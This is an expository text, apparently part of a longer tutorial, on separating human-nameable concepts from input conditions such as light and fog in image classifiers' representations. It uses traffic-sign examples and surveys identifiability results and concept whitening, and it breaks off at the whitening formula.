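# Separating human concepts and input conditions in the representations of image classifiers

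## What it means to separate concepts from input conditions

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 50". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of numerical operations called layers. A training procedure adjusts the layers' settings using labelled pictures. Between the picture and the label, the network computes lists of internal numbers. These usually mix information about the object in the picture (the sign is red, it has eight sides) with information about the conditions in which the picture was taken (at dusk, through fog, from far away). Researchers have tried to separate the two kinds of information, some during training and some afterwards. Engineers who have to vouch for a classifier's safety would like to use the result as evidence, so they need to know whether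 a neat separation indicates how the classifier behaves on real images.

### Feature extractor, head and latent space

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, write a classifier as a function $f: X \to Y$ and cut it in two:

$$f(x) = f_{head}(f_{enc}(x)), \qquad f_{enc}: X \to Z, \qquad f_{head}: Z \to Y.$$

The input $x$ is the picture as a list of pixel values. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 of them. $Y$ holds one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. The feature extractor $f_{enc}$ turns the picture into a vector $z$ of activations, and the head $f_{head}$ turns $z$ into class scores. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one unit (or neuron), the whole vector is the representation of the picture, and the space $Z$ of all such vectors is the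 latent space.

In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, the natural cut is between the convolutional layers and the fully connected layers that follow them, but other cuts are possible. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) uses the first ten layers of a classifier as its example of a feature extractor. The position of the cut matters because simple visual properties may show up mainly in early layers and fade later, as Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) note in *Attack logics, not outputs*. Wherever the cut is, the head receives only $z$, so it cannot restore a distinction that the feature extractor has dropped.

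### Concepts and conditions on a traffic sign

The word "concept" has a broad and a narrow use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it broadly, for any distinct, reusable unit of information that is recognisable across different instances, and explicitly includes units that no human could name. Only the narrow use helps with requirements and safety checks. In this use, a concept is a property of the depicted thing that people can name and label, such as "octagonal". An input condition is a property of how the image came about, such as light, weather, distance, viewpoint or camera. The term "factor" covers both concepts and input conditions.

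As a rough test, changing a concept may change the correct label, while changing an input condition should not. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) gave an early formal version of the second half of this test. It assumes a family of image manipulations, such as camera imprecision or a change of camera angle, and counts a decision as safe if no manipulation in the family changes the class within a given region around the image. The test has limits. If fog is too thick for anyone to read a stop sign, a classifier that still labels it "stop sign" with confidence is not performing well. Faded paint could count as either a concept or a condition.

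Traffic signs make a good running example because they are designed from a small set of visual elements. The road-sign ontology (a structured catalogue) in *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) describes each sign by shape, colour, text and icon, with 11 possible shapes for the plate. A traffic-sign classifier might have the concepts *red*, *octagonal* and *number* and the conditions *low light*, *fog* and *small size* (the sign fills few pixels, usually because it is far off). A stop sign is red and octagonal and has no number, while a European speed-limit sign is round, with a red rim and a number. *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes such a pair as logical facts. Red and white appear in both lists, so the classifier has to tell the signs apart by shape or lettering.

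Factors are entangled when the part of the representation that carries one also carries another, and disentangled when each has its own part. The smallest possible case shows the harm. Suppose the representation is one single unit with activation

$$h = 2\cdot red + octagonal - dark,$$

where *red* and *octagonal* are 0 or 1 and *dark* runs from 0 at noon to 1 at dusk. At noon a stop sign gives 3 and a speed-limit sign gives 2. A head that answers "stop sign" whenever $h$ exceeds 2.5 gets both right. At dusk the stop sign gives 2, exactly what the speed-limit sign gave at noon, and no head, however elaborate, can tell those two pictures apart. A second unit that carried *dark* alone would repair this, since the head could add it back.

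### Where entanglement comes from

One cause is that some concepts almost always occur together in the data. On real roads, octagonal signs say STOP, and hardly any other signs do. Dankworth and colleagues found this in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a standard collection of sign photographs. Only one of its classes is octagonal and only that class bears the word, so the two concepts cannot be distinguished using realistic images. They therefore generated 7,227 artificial signs, each combining one shape, one colour and one symbol on a random background, and deliberately included unrealistic combinations such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. Input conditions can also correlate with concepts. If a survey car photographed most of its stop signs in town at dusk and most of its speed limit signs on open roads at noon, low light would predict "stop sign".

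In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied what networks learn when two properties predict the label equally well. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on synthetic pictures in which shape and colour each determined the class. They then froze the networks and trained a simple linear decoder to recover each property from the activations. In AlexNet, the decoder recovered colour almost perfectly and shape considerably less well. In some layers, it recovered shape less well than from an untrained network. Training favoured whichever property was easier to decode beforehand, with colour ahead of shape and shape ahead of texture. So if the stop sign were the only red sign in a training set, one would expect the network to rely largely on *red* and to represent *octagonal* less strongly.

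Another cause is polysemanticity, where a single unit responds to several unrelated things. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. It also shows the images that most strongly activate an actual unit in the last layer of DINOv2, a large vision model, and they have no common subject. Such a unit need not be a sign of bad training. The superposition hypothesis, set out in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), holds that a network can store more features than it has units by giving them directions in latent space that are not at right angles, and that this works because few features are active in any one picture.

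A layer of two units can represent three concepts, such as *red*, *octagonal* and *number*, if their directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart in the plane. Projecting the activation vector onto a concept's direction gives the reading for that concept. A picture with only *red* gives 1 for *red* and −0.5 for the other two, while a stop sign, which is red and octagonal, gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A threshold of 0.25 identifies the concepts correctly in every combination except a red octagon with a number on it, where the three directions add up to zero, and road authorities don't use such signs. But each unit changes with at least two of the concepts, so inspecting the units one at a time doesn't separate the concepts. Superposition, the representation of more concepts than there are units, is the usual explanation of polysemantic units, which respond to several concepts, though researchers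 still dispute it.

Concepts also spread over many units. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* describes neural representations as often "entangled and distributed", where an analyst would prefer them disentangled and local. *Octagonal* may then exist only as a concept direction, a vector in latent space with small contributions from hundreds of units. Such a concept can be hard to notice even when the classifier depends on it. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to report an easy feature and a hard feature of its input, both correctly on every held-out example. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance in the activations and the hard one for about 5%. Most units that carried the hard feature carried a stronger signal about the easy one. The inputs were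 strings of zeros and ones, but the same researchers report similar biases in convolutional networks. An engineer looking at the most active units of a sign classifier might therefore see mostly signals about *red* and wrongly conclude that shape plays no part.

These causes call for different remedies. When a concept is spread across several units or shares units with other concepts, a better choice of axes can in principle recover it from the activations. But if *octagonal* and the word STOP always appear together in the available pictures, no analysis of the activations on those pictures can show which one a direction represents. Researchers would have to find or make pictures that have one without the other.

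### Readable, separate, used

An engineer who says that a classifier "has the concept *octagonal*" could mean that the concept is readable, separate, or used. It is readable if a probe (a small classifier that takes the frozen network's activations as input) can predict whether the sign is octagonal. It is separate if some part of the representation, such as a unit, a group of units or a direction, varies with *octagonal* and with nothing else. It is used if changing the part of the representation that encodes it changes the predicted class.

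Concepts can be readable from a representation without being separate in it. At noon, the single unit described above has activation $h = 2\cdot red + octagonal$. Its four possible values, 0 to 3, correspond to the four combinations of the two concepts, so anyone who knows the code can recover both without error. But neither concept has its own part of the representation. For example, raising the activation from 1 to 2 changes what it represents from an octagon that is not red to something red that is not an octagon.

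A network can also represent a concept separately without using that representation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three hidden units, which compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0. The last unit holds only $k$, so a probe on it succeeds perfectly, but its output weight is 0, so deleting it doesn't change the output. Similarly, a sign classifier could hold *octagonal* in a unit that the head gives no weight to, while the head uses some other feature that happens to mark stop signs in the training pictures. A feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it is called a shortcut.

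Dankworth and colleagues planted such a shortcut. They pasted a coloured rectangle of 5 by 5 pixels onto the left side of every GTSRB picture, with one colour per class, and trained five kinds of network on the altered pictures. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's signs that a network finds with how often it is right when it names that class (1 is perfect). When tested on the original pictures, a vision transformer trained this way scored 0.132, against 0.917 for the same design after ordinary training. A small convolutional network called M3 scored 0.989 and seems to have lost nothing. Networks trained on data with the same shortcut can therefore differ in how much they rely on it, so each has to be tested.

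The same experiment shows why a classifier that often satisfies a concept property may not be reasoning soundly. A concept property is a requirement written in concepts, such as "if red and octagonal, then stop sign". An if-then rule holds trivially whenever its "if" part is false, so if the concept outputs never indicate *octagonal*, the classifier satisfies the rule on every picture, whatever it bases its answers on. Dankworth and colleagues therefore refused to use rule compliance as their main measure.

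A network can use a concept without having the other two properties. The head with the threshold at 2.5 uses both *red* and *octagonal*, and uses them correctly at noon, although the two share one unit. A network can also use information that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in a picture. This kind of network cuts the picture into patches, keeps a vector for each, and computes its answer from a separate summary vector. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single object patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's vector with one from a picture with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the object patches, but the same kind of replacement changed the answer from one to two. They found this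 pattern across 20 pairs of pictures. The result shows that readability and use can differ, but it is little evidence of how often they do, because the study tested one network on an artificial task. An earlier review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), lists as a main limitation of probes that they find correlations between a representation and a property without showing that the property is involved in the prediction.

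### Requirements in words, computation on pixels

A classifier can be right without separated factors, but an assurer, the person who has to judge whether a system is safe enough, would want them mostly because people write requirements in terms of concepts and conditions. For example, a requirement might be "Recognise a red octagonal sign as a stop sign, also in low light and light fog". The network computes on 12,288 numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of them amount to an octagon in fog.

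In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) argue that people can describe a road scene by its signs, lanes, weather and illumination, but that a detailed specification at the pixel level is impossible because the combinations are practically infinite. They give the example of a network that systematically misses a stop sign under some triggering condition, so that the vehicle may fail to stop. Their paper covers networks that locate objects within a scene and excludes whole-image classifiers, but the same difficulty applies to those classifiers.

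The conditions in a requirement come from the operational design domain (ODD). The engineering society SAE International, in its 2021 standard J3016, defines the ODD as the set of circumstances for which the designers built the driving system: the places, the weather and surroundings, the times of day, and the features of road and traffic that must be present or absent. A crude example is "motorways, by day, without snow". Abrecht and colleagues distinguish this human description from the distribution of sensor data that reaches the network. Low light and fog, which the ODD describes in words, reach the network as changes in thousands of pixel values. The data depend on the ODD, but they can also shift while the ODD stays the same, such as when a camera ages.

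A disentangled representation could let engineers translate a requirement written in words into a region of latent space. If *red*, *octagonal* and *low light* each had a separate part of the latent space, an engineer could mark out the region where *red* and *octagonal* are high and *low light* takes any value the ODD allows, then check whether the head outputs "stop sign" throughout that region. Mangal and colleagues designed a specification language for roughly this kind of requirement. In one of their examples, whenever the network outputs "truck", the concept *wheels* must be more strongly present than *ears*. They also warn that finding a direction for a concept ordinarily takes hand-labelled data, and that the concepts may be so entangled that no such direction exists. Engineers therefore need evidence that a direction represents the concept they have assigned to it. If the direction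 labelled *octagonal* actually tracks the word STOP, a proof about that direction doesn't establish how the network classifies a stop sign whose lettering is covered by snow.

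## Choosing concepts, conditions and data that can tell them apart

Whether a direction tracks *octagonal* or the word STOP depends largely on decisions engineers make before they train or analyse anything. They choose which factors to name, where to get the labels and, often without noticing, which combinations of factors the pictures contain.

### Naming the factors

The concepts come from the task definition. For each class, an engineer lists what makes a sign belong to it, ideally from the regulation that defines the sign, and leaves out whatever tends to accompany it. The list for a stop sign includes *red*, *octagonal* and the word STOP, but not *street corner*. Together, the lists form a table with one row per concept and one column per class. Properties that exclude each other should form a single factor with several values. For example, a plate has exactly one shape, so treating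 the eleven shapes in the road-sign ontology as separate yes-or-no concepts would create impossible combinations, such as round and octagonal.

The conditions come from the ODD. If the ODD reads "daylight and dusk, light fog, signs up to 60 metres away", the list contains light, fog and distance, each with a range. The ranges need a measurable definition. *Low light* could mean few lux at the roadside or a low average pixel value, and a black lorry behind the sign lowers the average pixel value at noon without changing the lux at the roadside. The list should also include conditions that the ODD omits but the camera records, such as the camera model.

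A list made this way covers what the classifier should use and what it should tolerate, but it may miss what the classifier does use. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, note that people usually don't know in advance which concepts a model will rely on. They describe a widely distributed ResNet50 image classifier that labelled a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Their explanation method attributed the error partly to darkness, and most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns had dark backgrounds. Darkness, an input condition, had become a shortcut, and an engineer who had listed only concepts would have had no label to find it with.

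### Where the labels come from

People can recognise a faded or half-hidden octagon, but labelling every picture for every factor is slow and, Leemann and colleagues warn, can be prohibitively expensive. Annotators' errors also depend on the conditions, with more octagons missed in the dark than at noon, which matters for the arithmetic below.

A simulator avoids this problem because someone sets the shape and the fog density before the program draws the picture. The labels are exact and the program can draw every combination, as in the artificial signs of Dankworth and colleagues. But if the simulated fog differs from real fog, a direction that separates *fog* in the simulated pictures may not do so in photographs, so engineers still need some labelled photographs to check it.

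The easiest labels to obtain come from a vision-language model, a network trained on captioned pictures that scores how well a phrase fits a picture. An engineer can type "an octagonal sign" and have scores for a million pictures overnight. But octagons and the word STOP also occur together in captioned pictures, so the score may partly reflect the lettering. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It compares its own method, which uses no concept labels, with a "label-free" classifier whose concept scores derive from a vision-language model. Its own method agreed better with human concept labels, and the paper cites other reports of poor concept accuracy in the label-free design. This is only indirect evidence about the vision-language model's labels, because it concerns the finished classifier's concept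 scores. An engineer can easily check the labels directly by having people label a sample from every combination of factors, including octagons without STOP, and comparing the two sets of labels.

### Crossing the factors

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 pictures with the following counts.

| | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Octagonal | 450 | 50 |
| Not octagonal | 50 | 450 |

The correlation between *octagonal* and *bright* is

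$$\frac{450\cdot 450 - 50\cdot 50}{\sqrt{500\cdot 500\cdot 500\cdot 500}} = \frac{200{,}000}{250{,}000} = 0.8.$$

A detector that responds only to brightness, and labels every bright picture "octagonal", is correct on 900 of the 1,000 pictures, or 90%. A second detector that responds only to shape, and is wrong on one picture in ten at any brightness, also scores 90%. On a set with 250 pictures for each combination of shape and brightness, the brightness detector drops to 50%, which is chance level, while the shape detector stays at 90%.

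The engineer could have seen the difference in the original set by scoring each cell separately. The brightness detector gets 100% in the two large cells and 0% in the two small ones, while the shape detector gets about 90% in all four. However, scores from small cells are less precise. A measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 50 pictures and about 2 with 250.

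The counts also affect training. On the original set, a network that uses brightness alone is already 90% accurate, so learning the shape can add at most ten percentage points. Hermann and Lampinen found that training favours the easier of two predictive properties, which suggests that the network will often rely on brightness. In the balanced set, brightness doesn't help predict the shape. An engineer can approximate balance by collecting more pictures for the small cells, counting each picture in them nine times, or discarding 400 pictures from each large cell. None of this helps if the small cells are empty, because the labels for *octagonal* and *bright* are then identical, like those for *octagonal* and the word STOP in GTSRB.

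Label errors can undo part of the balancing. If annotators of the set with 250 pictures per cell missed one in five octagons in the dark and none in bright light, 50 dark octagons would be labelled "not octagonal". The brightness detector's measured score would rise from 50% to 55%, and the recorded correlation between *octagonal* and *bright* would be about 0.1, although the true correlation is zero.

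Each added factor doubles the number of cells in a full crossing. Three concepts and three conditions, each present or absent, make 64 cells, and ten factors make 1,024. Designs from experimental statistics can balance every pair among eleven factors with only twelve kinds of picture. They prevent any single factor from predicting another, but two factors together can still predict a third. For example, a set could contain equal numbers of bright large non-octagons, bright small octagons, dark large octagons and dark small non-octagons. Each pair of factors shows all four combinations equally often, yet a sign is octagonal exactly when it is either dark or small but not both. A detector could therefore score 100% from light and size alone. It seems sensible to fully cross the factors that appear together in a safety requirement and to balance the others in pairs.

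Some cells have no examples on the roads where the engineer collects pictures. Photographs from elsewhere can fill a few of them. Mexican stop signs, for example, are octagonal but have the word ALTO on them. For other cells, such as blue octagons, drawn pictures may be the only option.

### What pictures alone leave open

The discussion so far assumes that every factor is labelled. Many methods instead search for the factors in unlabelled pictures or activations, which raises the question of whether the data determine a unique separation. Statisticians call a factor identifiable if every model that satisfies the stated assumptions and perfectly fits the data also recovers it, apart from harmless differences such as the factors' order and scale.

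Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that without further assumptions this fails. The argument is easiest to see with two factors, $u_1$ for the shape of a sign's outline and $u_2$ for darkness, which vary independently and follow the standard Gaussian bell curve. Their joint density is

$$p(u_1,u_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{u_1^2+u_2^2}{2}\right).$$

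It depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane doesn't change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new factors,

$$\hat u_1 = \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat u_2 = \frac{u_2-u_1}{\sqrt 2},$$

which are again independent standard Gaussians. Now let $g$ be the process that turns $(u_1,u_2)$ into a picture. A second process can take $(\hat u_1,\hat u_2)$, rotate them back and then apply $g$. Both processes generate exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies. In the first, each factor changes one thing. In the second, raising $\hat u_1$ changes shape and darkness at once. A method that has only the pictures has no grounds for preferring the first.

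The theorem covers two or more independent factors that have a probability density, and it produces infinitely many such remixings in which every new factor depends on every old one. The factors don't have to be Gaussian. If they are uniform, one can stretch each into a Gaussian, rotate them together, and compress the results back into uniform factors. Independent factors of this kind are also perfectly crossed, since every combination occurs in the right proportion. Crossing makes labelled factors testable, but a method without labels can't find the axes from crossing alone.

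Locatello and colleagues note that their result concerns arbitrary generating processes. Real pictures may have structure that a method could exploit, provided the method is built around that structure and the data have it. Their experiments suggest that the methods of the time did not do this reliably. They trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods with six strengths of the separating penalty, 50 random starting points and seven datasets of simple pictures. The random start and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the well-separated models without labels for the factors.

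Class labels don't close the gap either. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows that a classifier's answers don't fix what its representation contains. Take a feature extractor $h$ and a head $c$, append any extra quantity $q(x)$ to the representation, and let the new head ignore it:

$$h^q(x) = (h(x),\, q(x)), \qquad c^q(u,v) = c(u).$$

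The predictions stay the same, but the representation may now encode the light level, the camera model or anything else. Rotating the activations also leaves the predictions unchanged if the head first rotates them back. We can infer a property of the representation from the predictions only if it holds for every permitted split into feature extractor and head that yields those predictions. This generally isn't true of separation. A good score in all four cells is therefore evidence that the classifier's answers don't depend on brightness, but not that brightness has its own part of the latent space.

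Fixing the head in advance doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the head must answer "stop sign" when the *red* and *octagonal* scores are both high, a network that swaps the two scores gives the same answers on every picture. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions that would determine both the concepts and the head. In its experiments, existing methods often failed to meet those conditions, even with several remedies combined.

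### Using the way factors change the picture

One solution is to assume something about how each factor affects the pixels. Leemann and colleagues do this for a network that is already trained. They assume that its activations $z$ are a linear mixture of the factors, $z = Du$, where $u$ lists the factor values and the matrix $D$ is invertible. They look for a matrix $M$, whose rows are concept directions, such that $Mz$ recovers the factors up to order and scale.

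Two classical methods solve this when the factors are unrelated. Principal component analysis works if the factors are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie at right angles in latent space. Independent component analysis does not require right angles, but the factors must be statistically independent and at most one can be Gaussian. Under these conditions, the rotation argument does not apply. Neither method is guaranteed to work on the 1,000 pictures, because their factors have a correlation of 0.8.

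For correlated factors, Leemann and colleagues turn to the Jacobian of the generating process, a table that records how much each pixel changes when one factor changes slightly. Their first criterion, disjoint mechanisms, requires that no pixel respond to more than one factor in any given picture. The second, independent mechanisms, is weaker: for any two factors $i$ and $j$, the patterns of change must be orthogonal, so that

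$$\sum_{l} \frac{\partial x_l}{\partial u_i}\,\frac{\partial x_l}{\partial u_j} = 0,$$

where $l$ runs over the pixels. It needs an extra condition, because two factors that always act with the same relative strength remain ambiguous. Their example is a sky that one could divide into left and right halves or equally well into upper and lower ones. Both criteria also require a "faithful" feature extractor, one that preserves the factors linearly and doesn't react to changes in the picture that no factor could cause. Under these assumptions, a search for directions whose pixel gradients are disjoint (or orthogonal) recovers the factors however strongly they correlate.

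Input conditions fit these assumptions poorly. Darkness changes almost every pixel, so it can't be disjoint from *octagonal*. For orthogonality, a short calculation helps. Let $s$ be the picture in full light and model darkness $d$ as dimming, $x = (1-d)\,s$. For any other factor $u$, the sum above becomes

$$-(1-d)\; s\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} = -\frac{1-d}{2}\,\frac{\partial \lVert s\rVert^2}{\partial u}.$$

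It is zero only if changing $u$ leaves the sum of the squared pixel values unchanged. Reshaping a white disc on a dark background into an octagon of equal area roughly satisfies this. Moving the camera closer to a bright sign doesn't, because the sign then covers more of the dark background. Darkness and distance, two conditions in almost any driving ODD, therefore violate even the weaker criterion.

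The experiments support the theory on images made for the test, but the results are more modest elsewhere. Leemann and colleagues scored separation from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each direction predicts exactly one factor and each factor has one direction. On images of four bars that occupy separate pixels, the disjointness criterion scored 1.00 and the orthogonality criterion 0.24. On images of a single bar that varied in colour, width and position, disjointness scored 0.26 and orthogonality 1.00. They then made pairs of factors correlate in Shapes3D, a set of drawn scenes with six factors. Four kinds of autoencoder (networks that compress images and rebuild them) failed to separate the correlated factors on their own. In eleven of twelve cases, one of the two criteria separated the factors better than the autoencoder's own axes and both classical methods, with gains of up to 29% over the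 axes.

The scores were lower for a network trained only to classify, which is the case that matters to an assurer. Without correlation, independent component analysis reached 0.652. With correlation, the disjointness criterion scored highest at each of the three strengths tested, but only between 0.39 and 0.44. The criterion was also applied to a ResNet50 trained on photographs of birds, where one of the directions ordered the pictures from black birds to white ones. That test has no comparable score because the factors that generate photographs are not known.

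An engineer can check several of the assumptions. Factor labels show whether the factors are correlated. With a simulator, the engineer can change one factor slightly, subtract one image from the other, and test whether the difference patterns of two factors overlap or are orthogonal. Photographs don't allow this test, because one can't change a sign from an octagon to a circle while keeping the rest of the street the same. Fitting a linear map from the known factor values to the activations shows how nearly linear the mixture is. Leemann and colleagues say that real images don't strictly meet their requirements in most practical cases.

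Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, connect the orthogonality condition to crossed data. For models that learn the whole generating process, they prove that factors are identifiable, even when they depend on each other, under two main assumptions. The factors must change the image in orthogonal ways (with a further technical restriction on how their effects interact), and every combination of values within the factors' ranges must be possible. Their example is a ball on a rectangular field, whose position can be given by length and width or by distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions satisfy the orthogonality condition, but only length and width can occur in every combination, because the largest distances occur only at the angles that point to the corners.

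The second assumption also rules out the plain rotation. If two factors range freely over a square, rotating them by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, and at a corner of the diamond one factor's extreme value occurs with only one value of the other. The stretched rotation keeps the square intact but generally breaks orthogonality. Locatello and colleagues ruled out separation only in the absence of assumptions like these, so their impossibility claim is compatible with the result of Simon and colleagues, who present it as a challenge to that claim.

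An engineer can easily make a rough check of the all-combinations assumption by counting the pictures that show each combination. The set with 450, 50, 50 and 450 pictures passes despite its correlation of 0.8, and the set with two empty cells fails. The theorem assumes continuous factors and unlimited data, so a count over coarse cells can reveal a violation but can't prove that the assumption holds. The supporting evidence is also synthetic. In 720 training runs with three, six or nine factors, unconstrained models fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors, while models with an orthogonality penalty often recovered them almost perfectly. Results were similar for dependent and independent factors. On Shapes3D, removing the built-in pressure towards orthogonality from a variational autoencoder (explained in a later section) lowered the average separation score from 0.53 to 0.18.

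### Using datasets that differ in known ways

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, need no assumption about pixels changing in orthogonal ways. They rely on several datasets that differ in which concepts someone selected for. A concept's value in a picture is the projection $\langle a, z\rangle$ onto its direction $a$. Collecting the dark red objects from a large collection amounts to keeping pictures whose value for *red* lies near some number $b$. Human or automatic selection is imprecise, so they model it as a noisy reading with Gaussian error of variance $\sigma^2$. If $p(z)$ describes the unfiltered pictures, the selected ones follow

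$$p_C(z) \propto p(z)\,\exp\left(-\frac{(b-\langle a,z\rangle)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The logarithm of the ratio $p_C(z)/p(z)$ is a quadratic function of $\langle a,z\rangle$ alone. A network trained to distinguish selected from unselected pictures estimates this ratio. The unknown distribution $p$ cancels, so the concepts can be correlated in the original collection. With enough different selections, the quadratics determine the concepts up to scale, shift and order.

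An engineer can check on paper whether the datasets are enough. For $n$ concepts, the theorem requires at least $n+2$ datasets, one of them unfiltered. Five concepts therefore need at least seven datasets, even if the latent space has 1,000 dimensions. Methods for recovering the full generating process need a number that grows with the dimension. For every ordered pair of concepts, some dataset must select on the first but not on the second. The selected values must also vary in the right way.

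Take *octagonal* and *red*, with $\sigma = 1$ and values 0 and 1. Let the first dataset select octagonal signs, the second red signs, and the third signs that are neither. One matrix, $S$, records which concepts each dataset selects on, and another, $B$, records the selected values:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The condition is that $S$ has rank $n$, here 2, and that some vector $v$ satisfies $v^\top S = 0$ while $v^\top B$ has no zero entry. Here $v=(1,1,-1)$ gives $v^\top B=(1,1)$, so the condition holds. It would fail if the third dataset contained the red octagons instead, because its row of $B$ would be $(1,1)$ and $v^\top B$ would be $(0,0)$. This rules out stop signs, which an engineer would probably think of first.

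Other assumptions are harder to verify. The concepts must be linear in some latent space, the selection error must be Gaussian, and two different latent vectors must never produce the same picture. The theorem also assumes that $p$ has a density, which implies that no concept is an exact function of the others. If every octagon in the collection bears the word STOP and no other shape does, selecting for the shape and selecting for the word return the same pictures. The check on paper then passes even though the data cannot separate the two concepts. The engineer should therefore count the pictures on which two selections differ. Rajendran and colleagues recovered two to four concepts from synthetic numerical data, with average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 between true and recovered values. Their other experiments used a language model, so they did not test the method on images.

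Classes can be used much like the filtered datasets. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove that concepts can be identified from differences between classes, without assuming linearity or a particular form of the generating process. Their main condition, structural diversity, is equivalent to the earlier pairwise check, applied to the class-by-concept table. For every ordered pair of concepts, some class must have the first without the second.

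This condition can easily fail, even in a small table of traffic signs. Suppose the stop sign has the concepts *red* and *octagonal*, and the speed-limit sign has *red* and *number*. The condition holds for *octagonal* because the speed-limit sign is red without being octagonal. It fails for *red* because no class is octagonal or has a number without also being red, so the recovered version of *red* may contain some *octagonal* or some *number*. Zheng and colleagues prove a partial guarantee for such cases, under which comparing the two classes still separates *octagonal* from the concepts of the speed-limit sign. Adding a class of artificial blue octagons with numbers on them would make the condition hold for *red*, since that class has both of the other concepts without *red*.

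Zheng and colleagues' framework treats factors that don't depend on the class, such as lighting, separately from the class concepts. The guarantee covers separating these factors as a group from the class concepts, but separating them from each other takes further conditions. An engineer can check whether lighting is independent of the class by counting pictures. In the 1,000 pictures it isn't, since 90% of the octagonal signs are bright and only 10% of the others are. The theorem also requires that concepts vary independently within a class, which can be checked with labels for the factors. Zheng and colleagues tested real images mainly by inspection. They found plausible factors such as sleeve length and heel height in small pictures of clothing, but some concepts stayed entangled in photographs of faces.

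### Thick fog, wrong models and missing combinations

Several of these theorems assume that the image determines the factors, and bad conditions undermine that assumption. In thick fog, a round sign and an octagonal one can produce the same grey patch. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) extends some identifiability results to non-invertible generating processes, but it identifies groups of factors and cannot recover a shape hidden by fog. An engineer can at least measure where the assumption fails, by finding the fog density at which people no longer agree on the shape, and limit any claim of separation to lighter fog.

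A more general weakness is that the guarantees assume the true process belongs to the chosen family of models. What happens when it doesn't is largely an open question, which *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* lists as a direction for future work. Guarantees for sparse autoencoders, a method for finding concepts in activations that a later section covers, also depend on assumptions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that their underlying problem has no unique solution without conditions on the learned concept directions, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only in the extreme case where hardly any concepts are active at once.

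Some combinations of conditions may be missing from the data. An engineer may have pictures taken on clear days, on foggy days and on clear nights, but none of fog at night. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe each condition $a$ by how it shifts the distribution of the latent concepts $c$ relative to a reference condition $a_0$, $\log p(c\mid a) - \log p(c\mid a_0)$. They show that two models that agree on all observed conditions also agree on an unobserved one exactly when the relation between their shifts extends to it. If, for instance, the shift for fog at night is the sum of the shifts for fog and for night, models that agree on the three observed conditions also agree on fog at night. Headlights make that assumption doubtful, because fog scatters their light back at the camera only when they are on. The result is purely theoretical, and an engineer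 who wants to rely on additivity would need at least a small test set of photographs taken in fog at night.

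## Training a layer whose axes match concepts

A rotation can mix two factors without changing the pictures, so an engineer can't find the right axes from unlabelled pictures. With labelled examples of each concept, the engineer can choose the rotation that gives each concept its own axis. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) builds this rotation into a network layer called concept whitening. The layer removes the correlations between units and then rotates the result, so that one unit should respond to *octagonal*, another to *red*, and so on.

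Chen and colleagues wanted an alternative to searching a trained network for concept directions. They point out that the activations in an ordinary network may all lie far from the origin. The vectors from the origin to the red signs and to the octagonal signs then point almost the same way, as would the vectors to any other group. Centring the activations solves this, but the cloud of activations may still be long and narrow, and two unrelated concepts at the same end will seem alike.

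### Whitening and rotation

Let $z$ be the vector of activations for one picture, $\mu$ the mean of these vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which holds each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere. Whitening computes

$$\psi(z) = W(z-\mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

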